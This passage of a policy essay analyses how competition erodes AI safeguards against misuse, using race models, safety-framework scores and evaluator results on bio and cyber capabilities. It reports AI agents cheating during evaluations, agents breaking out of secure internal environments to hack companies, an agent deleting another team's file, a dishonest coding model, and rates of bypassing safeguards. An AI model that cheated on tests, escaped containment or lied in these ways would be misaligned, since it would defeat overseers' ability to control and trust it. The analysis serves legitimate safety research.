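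Hughes and colleagues propose tracking part of this by following the prices criminals charge for undressed images over time, since buyers have a reason to pay someone else only while the images are difficult to make. Before Grok's change, criminals sold these images as a service, and one seller in 2023 charged a dollar for a single picture.

### Using two models together

Williams and colleagues cite research that found that combining models is more useful for causing harm than using either model alone. If so, lowering one model's safeguards can add to the risk even when every attacker already knows about a more weakly guarded model and can use it freely. Suppose that all 1,000 attackers in the example already use B and 100 succeed. If A then lowers its safeguards, all of them use both models, and 12% succeed, the total rises to 120.

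Attackers can already combine B with a guarded A by asking A only for help that it doesn't refuse, so the total includes some of the extra harm even now. But A would presumably contribute more with fewer safeguards. Some pairs of near-identical models may add little to each other, but similar overall scores don't establish this, because the models may be good at different things. OpenAI's threat reports document attackers using several models, but not whether this made them more successful.

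### Why the careful company's safeguards may matter later

Even if all the conditions hold today, lowering a safeguard can do harm later. Suppose everyone switches freely and gains nothing from combining models, so that 100 attackers succeed whether or not A is well guarded. B's maker then strengthens its safeguards to A's original level, perhaps because a regulator has ordered it to. The number who succeed falls to 10 if A has kept its safeguards, but stays at 100 if A has lowered them, because the attackers all move to A.

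A's safeguards were therefore worth keeping even while they prevented no misuse, because B's improvement would not have reduced misuse without them. An assessment based only on how total risk changes on the day of the decision would give them no value.

### Risks that substitute and risks that add

Misuse is unusual in that one dangerous model can substitute for another. An attacker who has B may not need A, so the risks from the two models partly overlap. Many other AI risks add up instead, and the companies' argument is much weaker for them.

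One of these is the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. If two models might each do so, the safety of one does nothing to cancel the danger from the other. When the failures are independent, and the models' individual probabilities of failure are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Two models at 1% each give 1.99%, almost double the risk from one. Ten give 9.6%.

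The formula assumes that models fail independently, which is a strong assumption. Developers use similar methods, so a flaw in one model may well be present in the others. If the models could only fail together, two models with a 1% risk each would still give a total risk of 1%. However, Williams and colleagues raise the possibility that several escaped models might amplify one another's harmful behaviour, which would make the outcome worse than the formula implies.

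Under the formula, another model also adds little risk when the total is already high. If two models each have an 80% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 96%, and a third such model adds only 3.2 percentage points. The third model's developer could accurately report a small marginal risk even though at least one failure was already very likely.

Other harms grow with the number of users. Williams and colleagues mention bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and damage to users' mental health. People harmed in these ways were not looking for a weakly guarded model, so switching between models does not offset the added harm when another model's safeguards weaken. Suppose that A has 7 million users and harms one in a million, while B has 3 million and harms ten in a million. The total is 37 people, and it rises to 100 if A lowers its safeguards to B's level. These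 figures match the first row of the table, where no attackers switch.

Opportunistic misuse, such as most of the image requests to Grok, is probably more like these harms than like a planned attack. A monitor that assumed all attackers were determined would overestimate how often they switch to another model, and too readily accept that one more weakly guarded model makes no difference.

### When the weaker model is open-weight

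The companies' argument is strongest when the rival model, B, is open-weight. Its maker can't withdraw it, so every attacker has a permanent alternative to A. A's safeguards also lose much of their later value, since nobody can strengthen the safeguards on existing copies of B.

Suppose only the well-guarded A exists at first. All 1,000 attackers use it and 10 succeed. Someone then releases B as an open-weight model, 300 attackers move to it, and the total number of successes rises to 37. As the other attackers hear about B and find easier ways to run it, the total climbs towards 100, even though A's maker changes nothing. Meanwhile, the number of successes that A would add by lowering its safeguards shrinks from 63 towards zero. This strengthens the company's argument even as total misuse rises, which is a good reason to monitor the total separately.

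An open-weight release can justify weaker safeguards elsewhere only for abilities that the open model has, so a company with a more capable model would still need to guard its model's additional abilities. How far the best open-weight models lag behind therefore matters, as does the cost of running them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) noted that many image generators could already run on a phone or laptop. But the forum users were still complaining about the demands of offline language models well after that. As running costs fall, an estimate of how many attackers would switch to open models could quickly go out of date.

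The effect also varies with the type of harm. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk to automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people, because users could adapt open models to depict a particular person and there were few good defences. The judgement about software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. It needs rechecking now that OpenAI has rated one of its own models Critical for cybersecurity.

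Although a government can't recall an open-weight model, it may be able to make harmful uses of it harder. Kapoor and colleagues thought authorities couldn't feasibly stop image models from spreading, but could crack down on versions tailored for abuse and on the distribution of the resulting images. App stores can also help. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer found them. The models behind such apps are still available, but people now have to look harder for a convenient way to use them.

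## How safety standards fall under competition

Competition can lower safety standards suddenly or gradually. In what Williams and colleagues call a "race to the bottom", one developer abandons a safety norm and the others quickly lower their own safeguards to stay competitive, so the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. When standards fall gradually, risk rises slowly, which Williams and colleagues compare to water heating around a frog.

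When standards fall suddenly, a government can identify when it happened and which developer caused it, so it has something specific to respond to. A slow fall can happen without any developer acting irresponsibly, and Williams and colleagues expect it to provoke less immediate public backlash. Either kind could also start by mistake. Companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate their rivals', and competitive pressure encourages both errors, so a company might lower its protections because it wrongly believes a rival has done so.

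### Forty small steps

Suppose five developers each take one step a quarter, and each step raises total risk by 3% of its current level. A step might be a slightly more capable model or a slightly weaker filter. After eight quarters the developers have taken 40 steps, and total risk is 1.03⁴⁰, or about 3.3, times its starting level.

| Quarters | Steps taken | Total risk (start = 1) | Increase reported at each step |
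|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.16 | 3% |
| 2 | 10 | 1.34 | 3% |
| 4 | 20 | 1.81 | 3% |
| 8 | 40 | 3.26 | 3% |

Suppose a rule forbids any step that takes total risk more than 50% above the baseline. If the baseline is the risk just before each step, all 40 steps pass easily. If the baseline stays at the starting level, the fourteenth step, in the third quarter, breaks the rule by raising total risk to 1.51.

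The fixed baseline has to cover every developer. A developer that carefully counted its own eight steps but ignored the other 32 would find that it had raised total risk by only 27%. Part of the rise comes from compounding. If each step added 3% of the starting level instead of the current one, total risk would end at 2.2 times its starting level.

Real developers also take steps that lower risk. If each developer offset its quarterly increase in risk with a 3% cut, total risk would stay roughly level, so a monitor would need to count improvements as carefully as lapses.

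### Whether OpenAI's promise stops the slide

OpenAI says that it would stay more protective than a weaker rival "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

If every developer made this promise and kept it, the lowest level of protection in the industry would never fall, because the developer with the weakest safeguards could not cite a weaker competitor as a reason to lower them. But all the other developers could lower their safeguards almost to that level.

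Suppose attackers make equal numbers of attempts on five developers' models. Four developers block 90% of the attempts and the fifth blocks 40%, so 20% get through overall. If the four careful developers lower their safeguards until they block 45%, they are all still more protective than the fifth, but 56% of attempts now get through. If the fifth developer has made no such promise and drops to 20%, the others can drop to 25% and still be more protective, and 76% of attempts then get through.

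The promise therefore slows the decline in standards but doesn't stop it unless the weakest developer is also bound. OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk" could stop the decline, but only if OpenAI measures the increase from a fixed starting point, which the clause doesn't specify. If OpenAI measures from the current level instead, every 3% step in the earlier example might meet the condition.

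### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how far competing teams would cut their precautions to build a powerful AI first. Their model has five main assumptions:

- Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
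- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than the speed a team gains by cutting corners. In a Nash equilibrium, each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others choose.

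Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three states of knowledge. With two teams, the probability of disaster is:

- when neither team knows anyone's capability, 1 − μ/(2e), falling to zero once μ reaches 2e;
- when each team knows only its own, 1 − 2μ/(3(e + 1)) for μ below e + 1, and (e + 1)²/(3μ²) above that;
- when both know both, 1 − μ/(3e) for μ below e, and 1 − μ/(3e) + (μ − e)³/(3eμ²) above that.

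Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following risks.

| Enmity e | Importance of skill μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In this model, risk is always lowest when competitors know neither their own capability nor their rival's. If they know their own, also knowing their rival's usually raises the risk when enmity is high, but can lower it when enmity is low and skill matters less.

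For example, suppose μ = 2, e = 1, and the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and wins, with a 25% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are known, the stronger team sees that its rival is close behind and cuts its safety level to 0.3, where the weaker team could tie only by abandoning all precautions. The chance of disaster rises to 70%, so knowing both capabilities makes this close race more dangerous. If the weaker team's capability were 0.4 instead, the stronger team would see that it had a comfortable lead and take full precautions.

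More competitors generally increase the risk too. With five teams instead of two, at μ = 2 and e = 1, the three risks rise from 0%, 33% and 42% to 60%, 67% and 67%. Extra teams reduce the risk only when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a team with low capability is then less likely to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises later work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which also found that fragmentation moves an industry's resources towards speed.

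The model covers only a disaster caused by the winner's own AI, whereas attackers can misuse any AI they can access, including a loser's. The model's percentages therefore don't apply to misuse, though the incentive to trade safety for speed probably does. Armstrong and colleagues also describe how teams might gradually reach the equilibrium, which may be very dangerous, as each cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others' cuts.

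### When knowledge helps

In the original model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the higher score always wins, so a narrow lead is worth almost any risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption by adding luck. A parameter called decisiveness sets how reliably a small lead produces a win. When decisiveness is high and the rivals are hostile, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge, as in the original model. When decisiveness is lower, public knowledge is safer, because a team gains little by reducing safety to overtake a close rival, and teams that learn they are far apart compete less.

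Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, so better information might have prevented much of the race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the American satellite programme sped up.

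The 2013 model is also limited because its teams choose only once, so they can't reward restraint or respond to cheating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If firms can hide new AI models until release, one can race in secret and build a lead before the other reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, mutual restraint lasts only if the delay before discovery is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that third-party evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay.

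Faster discovery through better monitoring doesn't always help, however. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. When trust is moderate, somewhat better monitoring can make a firm wait until it sees the other stop, which removes an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. Much better monitoring restores that equilibrium.

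People behave roughly as the models predict, at least in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A company's board has more at stake and more time to think than a participant in a game, but the experiment gives some reason to be careful about telling a developer that it is losing.

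### Who should see a monitor's findings

A monitor could publish a figure for total risk without revealing who is ahead. Publishing a comparison of companies' unreleased models is riskier, because it could show two leaders that they are nearly level. Releasing it only when the gap is wide wouldn't solve this, because companies would learn that no publication means a close race.

Publishing findings about companies' safeguards could weaken standards more directly. OpenAI can use its competitor clause only after rigorously confirming that a rival has weaker protections, and a monitor might provide that confirmation by naming the rival. Evidence of strong safeguards could instead strengthen standards, because Anthropic has promised to match competitors' protections in some circumstances. But if the monitor kept all its findings secret, companies would have to guess how well their rivals were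 protected, and they may be biased towards thinking that rivals are careless.

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a related choice, in which a laboratory finds proof that its model has a dangerous ability and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning helps defenders, for instance by prompting them to patch vulnerable software, but a rival may also take it as a sign of the laboratory's progress and speed up. Laboratories with a valuable lead stay silent more often, which weakens a voluntary warning as evidence of progress. If the laboratory can also use a narrower confidential channel, each public warning is much less likely to trigger a response from the rival.

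A monitor that published every dangerous finding would probably lose some of this protection. Advanced laboratories could no longer stay silent, and rivals would have less reason to discount what they read. This isn't a case for suppressing warnings, because Ding finds that voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk of an accident, even after counting the rival's response, when a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt everyone.

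The most defensible arrangement seems to be for a monitor to publish the total risk and its trend, give governments the details, and tell each developer privately about its own weaknesses. However, outsiders would then find it harder to check the monitor's work, and the most careless developer would avoid the embarrassment of a published ranking.

### Changes in written policy

Companies' published safety frameworks are the clearest record of whether standards have fallen. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed twelve of them for the research organisation SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

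Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24% (SaferAI had helped to write its framework), Meta at 21%, Google DeepMind at 20%, Microsoft and Amazon at 18%, xAI and NVIDIA at 16%, Magic at 11%, Naver at 10% and Cohere at 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk it would tolerate.

These scores measure how far companies are from a demanding standard. Determining whether a company has lowered its own standards requires comparing versions of its framework. Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both lost points. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in some situations with a statement that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind made several of its capability thresholds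 less precise and stopped naming the internal bodies that review decisions.

Stelling and colleagues also worry about frameworks that measure risk against competitors, and they lowered DeepMind's score for adding such a comparison in September 2025. But the same revision removed DeepMind's broader sentence about other organisations' protocols. The policy became vaguer in several places, but it is less clear that the policy became more dependent on competitors.

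The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and broader. In July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which cover actual harms and testing as well as written policy.

| Company | SaferAI score, December 2025 | Index grade, winter 2025 | Index grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
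| Meta | 21% | D | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

Among the Chinese companies, DeepSeek fell from D to F and Z.ai from D to D−, while Alibaba Cloud stayed at D−. The French company Mistral entered the index with an F. The Future of Life Institute has added indicators on safety incidents and military use since winter, which may explain part of the decline. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approach a danger line, and that some of them cite conditions about competitors.

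Competition is a plausible cause. Anthropic gave it as a reason, but it is harder to establish for xAI. Stelling and colleagues note that when a company changes its policy without explaining why, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. They also report that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded cybersecurity thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that the final framework, published the next month, omitted them.

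### Changes in the safeguards companies apply

A company can strengthen its protections even when it weakens its safety commitments. Anthropic removed the commitment to pause in its 2026 rewrite, but it had turned on its stronger "ASL-3" protections in May 2025 and says it has been improving them since. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was running under those protections. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-5 with refusal training, real-time monitoring and action against suspicious accounts to limit biological and chemical misuse. xAI had just loosened its framework, but it had added filters for biological and chemical weapons to Grok 4.

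According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI adopted a rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI argued that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The rule concerned honesty, not misuse, but the episode shows why a monitor couldn't rely on companies' written policies alone.

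Evidence that leading companies added safeguards against biological misuse during 2025 is stronger than evidence that they removed them. But a list of safeguards doesn't show how well they work or whether they kept pace with the models' capabilities, so total risk could have risen even as every company on the list added filters.

### The case for a race to the top

Some people expect competition to raise standards. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", in which a leading developer shows that strong safeguards are compatible with commercial success, putting pressure on its rivals to match them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the post announcing the policy's 2026 rewrite, said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. It also said that some companies had added biological weapons filters like Anthropic's,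 and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had begun to require frameworks.

This could continue for commercial reasons. Williams and colleagues suggest that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and talented staff, give a company more influence over future regulation, and protect it when something goes wrong. Public comparisons may also help. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company adopts a measure, others find it harder to call that measure impractical.

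But making some companies safer is much easier than ensuring that none has dangerously weak safeguards, and total misuse risk depends heavily on the company with the weakest. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic's. Six companies that promised in Seoul to publish one, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had not done so when SaferAI made its assessment. DeepSeek and Alibaba had made no such promise and had no framework.

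Even companies with frameworks have been slow to copy one another. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance measures, such as risk committees and independent audits, where the best commitments would score 75% and the median was 20%. Other industries have used these measures for decades, so a lack of technical knowledge can't explain much of this gap. However, some of the best commitments came from companies outside the frontier, and commitments may be easier to write down when a company faces less pressure to carry them out.

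Some of the improvement may also be due more to law than to competition. The Future of Life Institute notes that five leading companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. If rivals do follow a leader, they can also follow it when it lowers its standards, which is the worry about Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause.

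## Comparing capabilities and safeguards across developers

A monitor would have to test how well each developer's safeguards work and how much harm the developer's models could do without them. Companies need to do the same on a smaller scale when they compare themselves with a rival, and they are poorly placed for it.

### Why a company cannot reliably judge a rival

A company must establish that a rival's model has crossed a capability threshold and that the rival's safeguards are weaker before it can use that rival to justify weakening its own. Williams and colleagues explain how the company could get either judgement wrong.

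Companies find it hard to measure the capabilities of even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. To assess a rival's model, a company may have to rely on the rival's published results, which can be incomplete, come from different tests or exaggerate the model's performance. It can also question the model through an ordinary account, but if the model refuses to answer, the company can't tell whether it was able to.

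It is also hard to confirm that a rival's safeguards are weak. Developers keep some protections confidential, and a model's behaviour may not reveal the rest. Developers can also reach the same level of protection with different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to evaluate their own safeguards, so they are unlikely to evaluate a rival's well.

Outsiders can miss weaknesses in a model when separate filters hide them. In autumn 2026, SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one test that asked for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Versions with full safeguards refused every request, but an early version refused only 2.1% when OpenAI switched off its separate filters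 for biological content. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters. Someone with an ordinary account would have seen every request refused both before and after the update.

Even a company that assesses its rivals' models fairly accurately could often be wrong when it judges one to be both dangerous and weakly guarded. Suppose that 10 of 100 rival models fit that description. If the company correctly flags 9 of those 10 but also flags 10% of the other 90, half of the 18 models it flags would be mistakes.

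Developers have sometimes agreed to test one another's models, which helps. But a company that wants permission to relax its safeguards has a stake in the result, and its rival has good reason not to share a model without safeguards.

### What a body with access to every developer could do

A monitor could give every model the same tests, put the same effort into drawing out its abilities, and examine versions without safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already do some of this. Much of their access is voluntary. In May 2026, for example, AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

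Testing effort affects results because a model can do more with better tools, more attempts and a larger computing budget. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

The same number of tokens can cost an attacker far more on one model than on another. AISI estimated that a long test of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. More attempts won't always make up for a weaker model, but a monitor should probably compare models at equal cost as well as equal token budgets.

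Versions without safeguards let testers measure what a model can do on questions it would normally refuse. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 dangerous questions and correctly answers 36 of the other 60. Its score is 36% if refusals count as failures and 60% if the tester leaves them out. The 60% would be too high if the refused questions were the hardest ones. With a version that doesn't refuse, the tester doesn't have to guess how the model would have done on those 40 questions. OpenAI gave SecureBio one for this purpose.

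Testers also have to check how a model got its score. AISI found models cheating during its evaluations by going outside the permitted scope or taking prohibited actions. It used another AI model to review the test records, and warned that this method may have missed some cases. If one developer's models cheat more than another's, comparing raw scores could rank the models in the wrong order.

### What to track for each model

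A monitor concerned with misuse would need at least five kinds of information about each model.

| What to track | How to measure it | Who holds the information |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Identical tests with safeguards off | Anyone can test an open-weight model, but only the developer can supply an unguarded version of a closed one |
| Effort needed to defeat the safeguards | Time or number of attempts that skilled testers need | Outside testers can measure part of it, and the developer knows about its filters and account bans |
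| Security of the model's files | Audits and simulated break-ins, judged against a common scale | The developer and any company that hosts the model |
| Users with reduced restrictions | Counts by type of user, the checks they passed and the restrictions lifted | The developer and companies that resell access |
| Capability of unreleased models in internal use | The same capability tests, repeated during development | The developer |

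The effort needed to bypass a safeguard is a better measure of its strength than a pass or fail result, because testers can eventually get past almost any safeguard. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested by December 2025 was vulnerable to some form of bypass, but protection varied between companies. As a sign of progress, the announcement cited how long AISI's testers took to find a general way around a model's safeguards.

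A developer's other safeguards are less effective if its model weights are poorly secured. Someone who steals the weights can run the model privately and remove its protections, as anyone can with an open-weight model. A monitor would need to inspect the company's systems to judge how secure the weights are, because it can't learn this by questioning the model.

Developers also lift restrictions for some users for good reasons. A vaccine researcher, for example, may need answers that a company withholds from the public. But a model can look well guarded in every public test while thousands of people use a version with fewer filters. It matters how many people have this access, how the developer checks their identities, and whether someone else could take over their accounts.

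Unreleased models matter because staff or thieves could misuse them, and because they show what the public will soon be able to use. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Nobody had directed the agents to attack, so these were not cases of misuse, but a malicious insider could direct the same abilities at a chosen target. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its public release. That may be long enough to find a faulty safeguard, but a monitor following internal use would have to start earlier.

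### Results in biology

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, in areas including biology and chemistry. SecureBio has more recent figures from its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, compared with 21.6% for experts. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same, and OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored roughly three percentage points lower.

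On SecureBio's other tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on questions about human pathogens and worse on molecular biology. With no biological safeguards, it scored 69.8% on the test of evading DNA checks, compared with 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio concluded that biological capability was not distinctly higher. A monitor that used only the virology questions would have recorded a small rise in danger.

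These scores also don't measure the probability of an attack, because a person who gets correct answers about viruses from an AI model still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) discusses the gap between biosecurity tests and estimates of real-world risk.

Safeguards can change after a model's release, so a single comparison soon goes out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test of 542 biology prompts that SecureBio now repeats on models from ten developers. Its scores include the share of hazardous prompts that a model refuses and the share of harmless or borderline prompts that it answers. Between early October and early November 2026, the refusal score of xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% to about 80%. The refusal score of an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro,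 had risen from 46% to 74% in repeat tests.

BioTIER's score for harmless prompts helps distinguish a weaker safeguard from a more precise one. In one week, Claude Opus 5.5 went from answering 37.3% of these prompts to 56.7%, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. A monitor that counted only total refusals would have concluded that Anthropic had relaxed its protections against misuse. But BioTIER measures how often a model refuses, not how long a determined attacker would need to get an answer.

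### Results in cyber

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the model's files. The testers disabled some of the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not hide their abilities. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

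ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Another test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the American models' average ExploitBench score.

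| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 76.2% on average | 32.2% |
| ExploitBench, flaws that let the model run any code it chose | 20 of 41 on average | 0 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, steps completed out of 32 | 28.5 on average | 17 on average |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 for the two most reliable | 1 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the simulated attack. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts shows only that it could take over a small, weakly defended network once someone had given it a way in. The institutes could run only some of their tests because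 of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone.

Moonshot's next version was much closer to the frontier. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), the new model matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that Kimi completed the full attack on one network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network.

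Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. Anyone can download Kimi, whereas Anthropic restricts access to Mythos. The two models had similar capability scores but very different safeguards, so a monitor would need to measure both to see why Kimi adds more to misuse risk.

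Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot tested the model's ability to write code that exploits software flaws, and deliberately weakened it, before publishing the model's files. AISI's results suggest that the model kept a good deal of its ability to attack networks, which also depends on planning and persistence. Users may be able to restore some of the exploit-writing skill by training the model further.

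### A public tracker of AI behaviour

The security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of this kind, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. The tracker has 17 sets of tests and 78 model reports. Gray Swan runs new models on the tests, publishes the results, and keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

The results that attracted the most attention were about cheating by AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a file that another team was still using. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so a single grade for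 each company would hide large differences between its models.

This test measures cheating by AI agents, so a monitor could not use the 0.8% or the 62.8% to estimate the risk of people misusing a model. A model that does its tasks without cheating could still help someone build a weapon.

Other tests in the tracker are relevant to misuse. Gray Swan tested 54 models and measured how often a single attempt to get past their safeguards produced help with biological or chemical weapons. The rate for biological weapons was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts succeeded independently at these rates, an attacker would need an average of about 34 attempts against Astra and 16 against Neon.

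Bans could greatly reduce these odds. If both companies closed an account after ten attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success would be about 25% with Astra and 47% with Neon. With 100 attempts, it would be above 94% for both. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures, and a banned attacker can open a new account. A monitor would still need to know how quickly each company notices repeated attempts, which public tests of the model can't fully measure.

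Gray Swan's figures also reduce what a monitor would gain by keeping its own comparisons confidential, because a company looking for evidence that a rival has weaker safeguards can already find some on a public website.

### How far open-weight models trail

Safeguards on closed models can't reduce misuse risk below the level that open-weight models allow. Suppose that, out of 1,000 attackers, 25 would succeed with the best open-weight model and 60 with the best closed model if it had no safeguards. Perfect safeguards on every closed model would reduce the number who succeed from 60 to 25. If 40 would succeed with the next open-weight model, the minimum would rise to 40.

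The actual number may be lower as long as some attackers can't find or run the open-weight model. To lower it further, governments would have to rely on other defences, such as screening DNA orders or patching vulnerable software.

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag, the time between the release of an open-weight model and that of the earlier closed model it matches. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives an estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares general test scores.

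| Source and date | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | About 5 months, from June to the release of the files in November |

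Estimates of the gap differ partly because they use different tests. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on a broad set of tests, while AISI put it five months behind on short cyber tasks. On the longer simulated attack, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a model released seven months earlier. All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that developers have released or announced, so the gap to the best unreleased models is probably larger.

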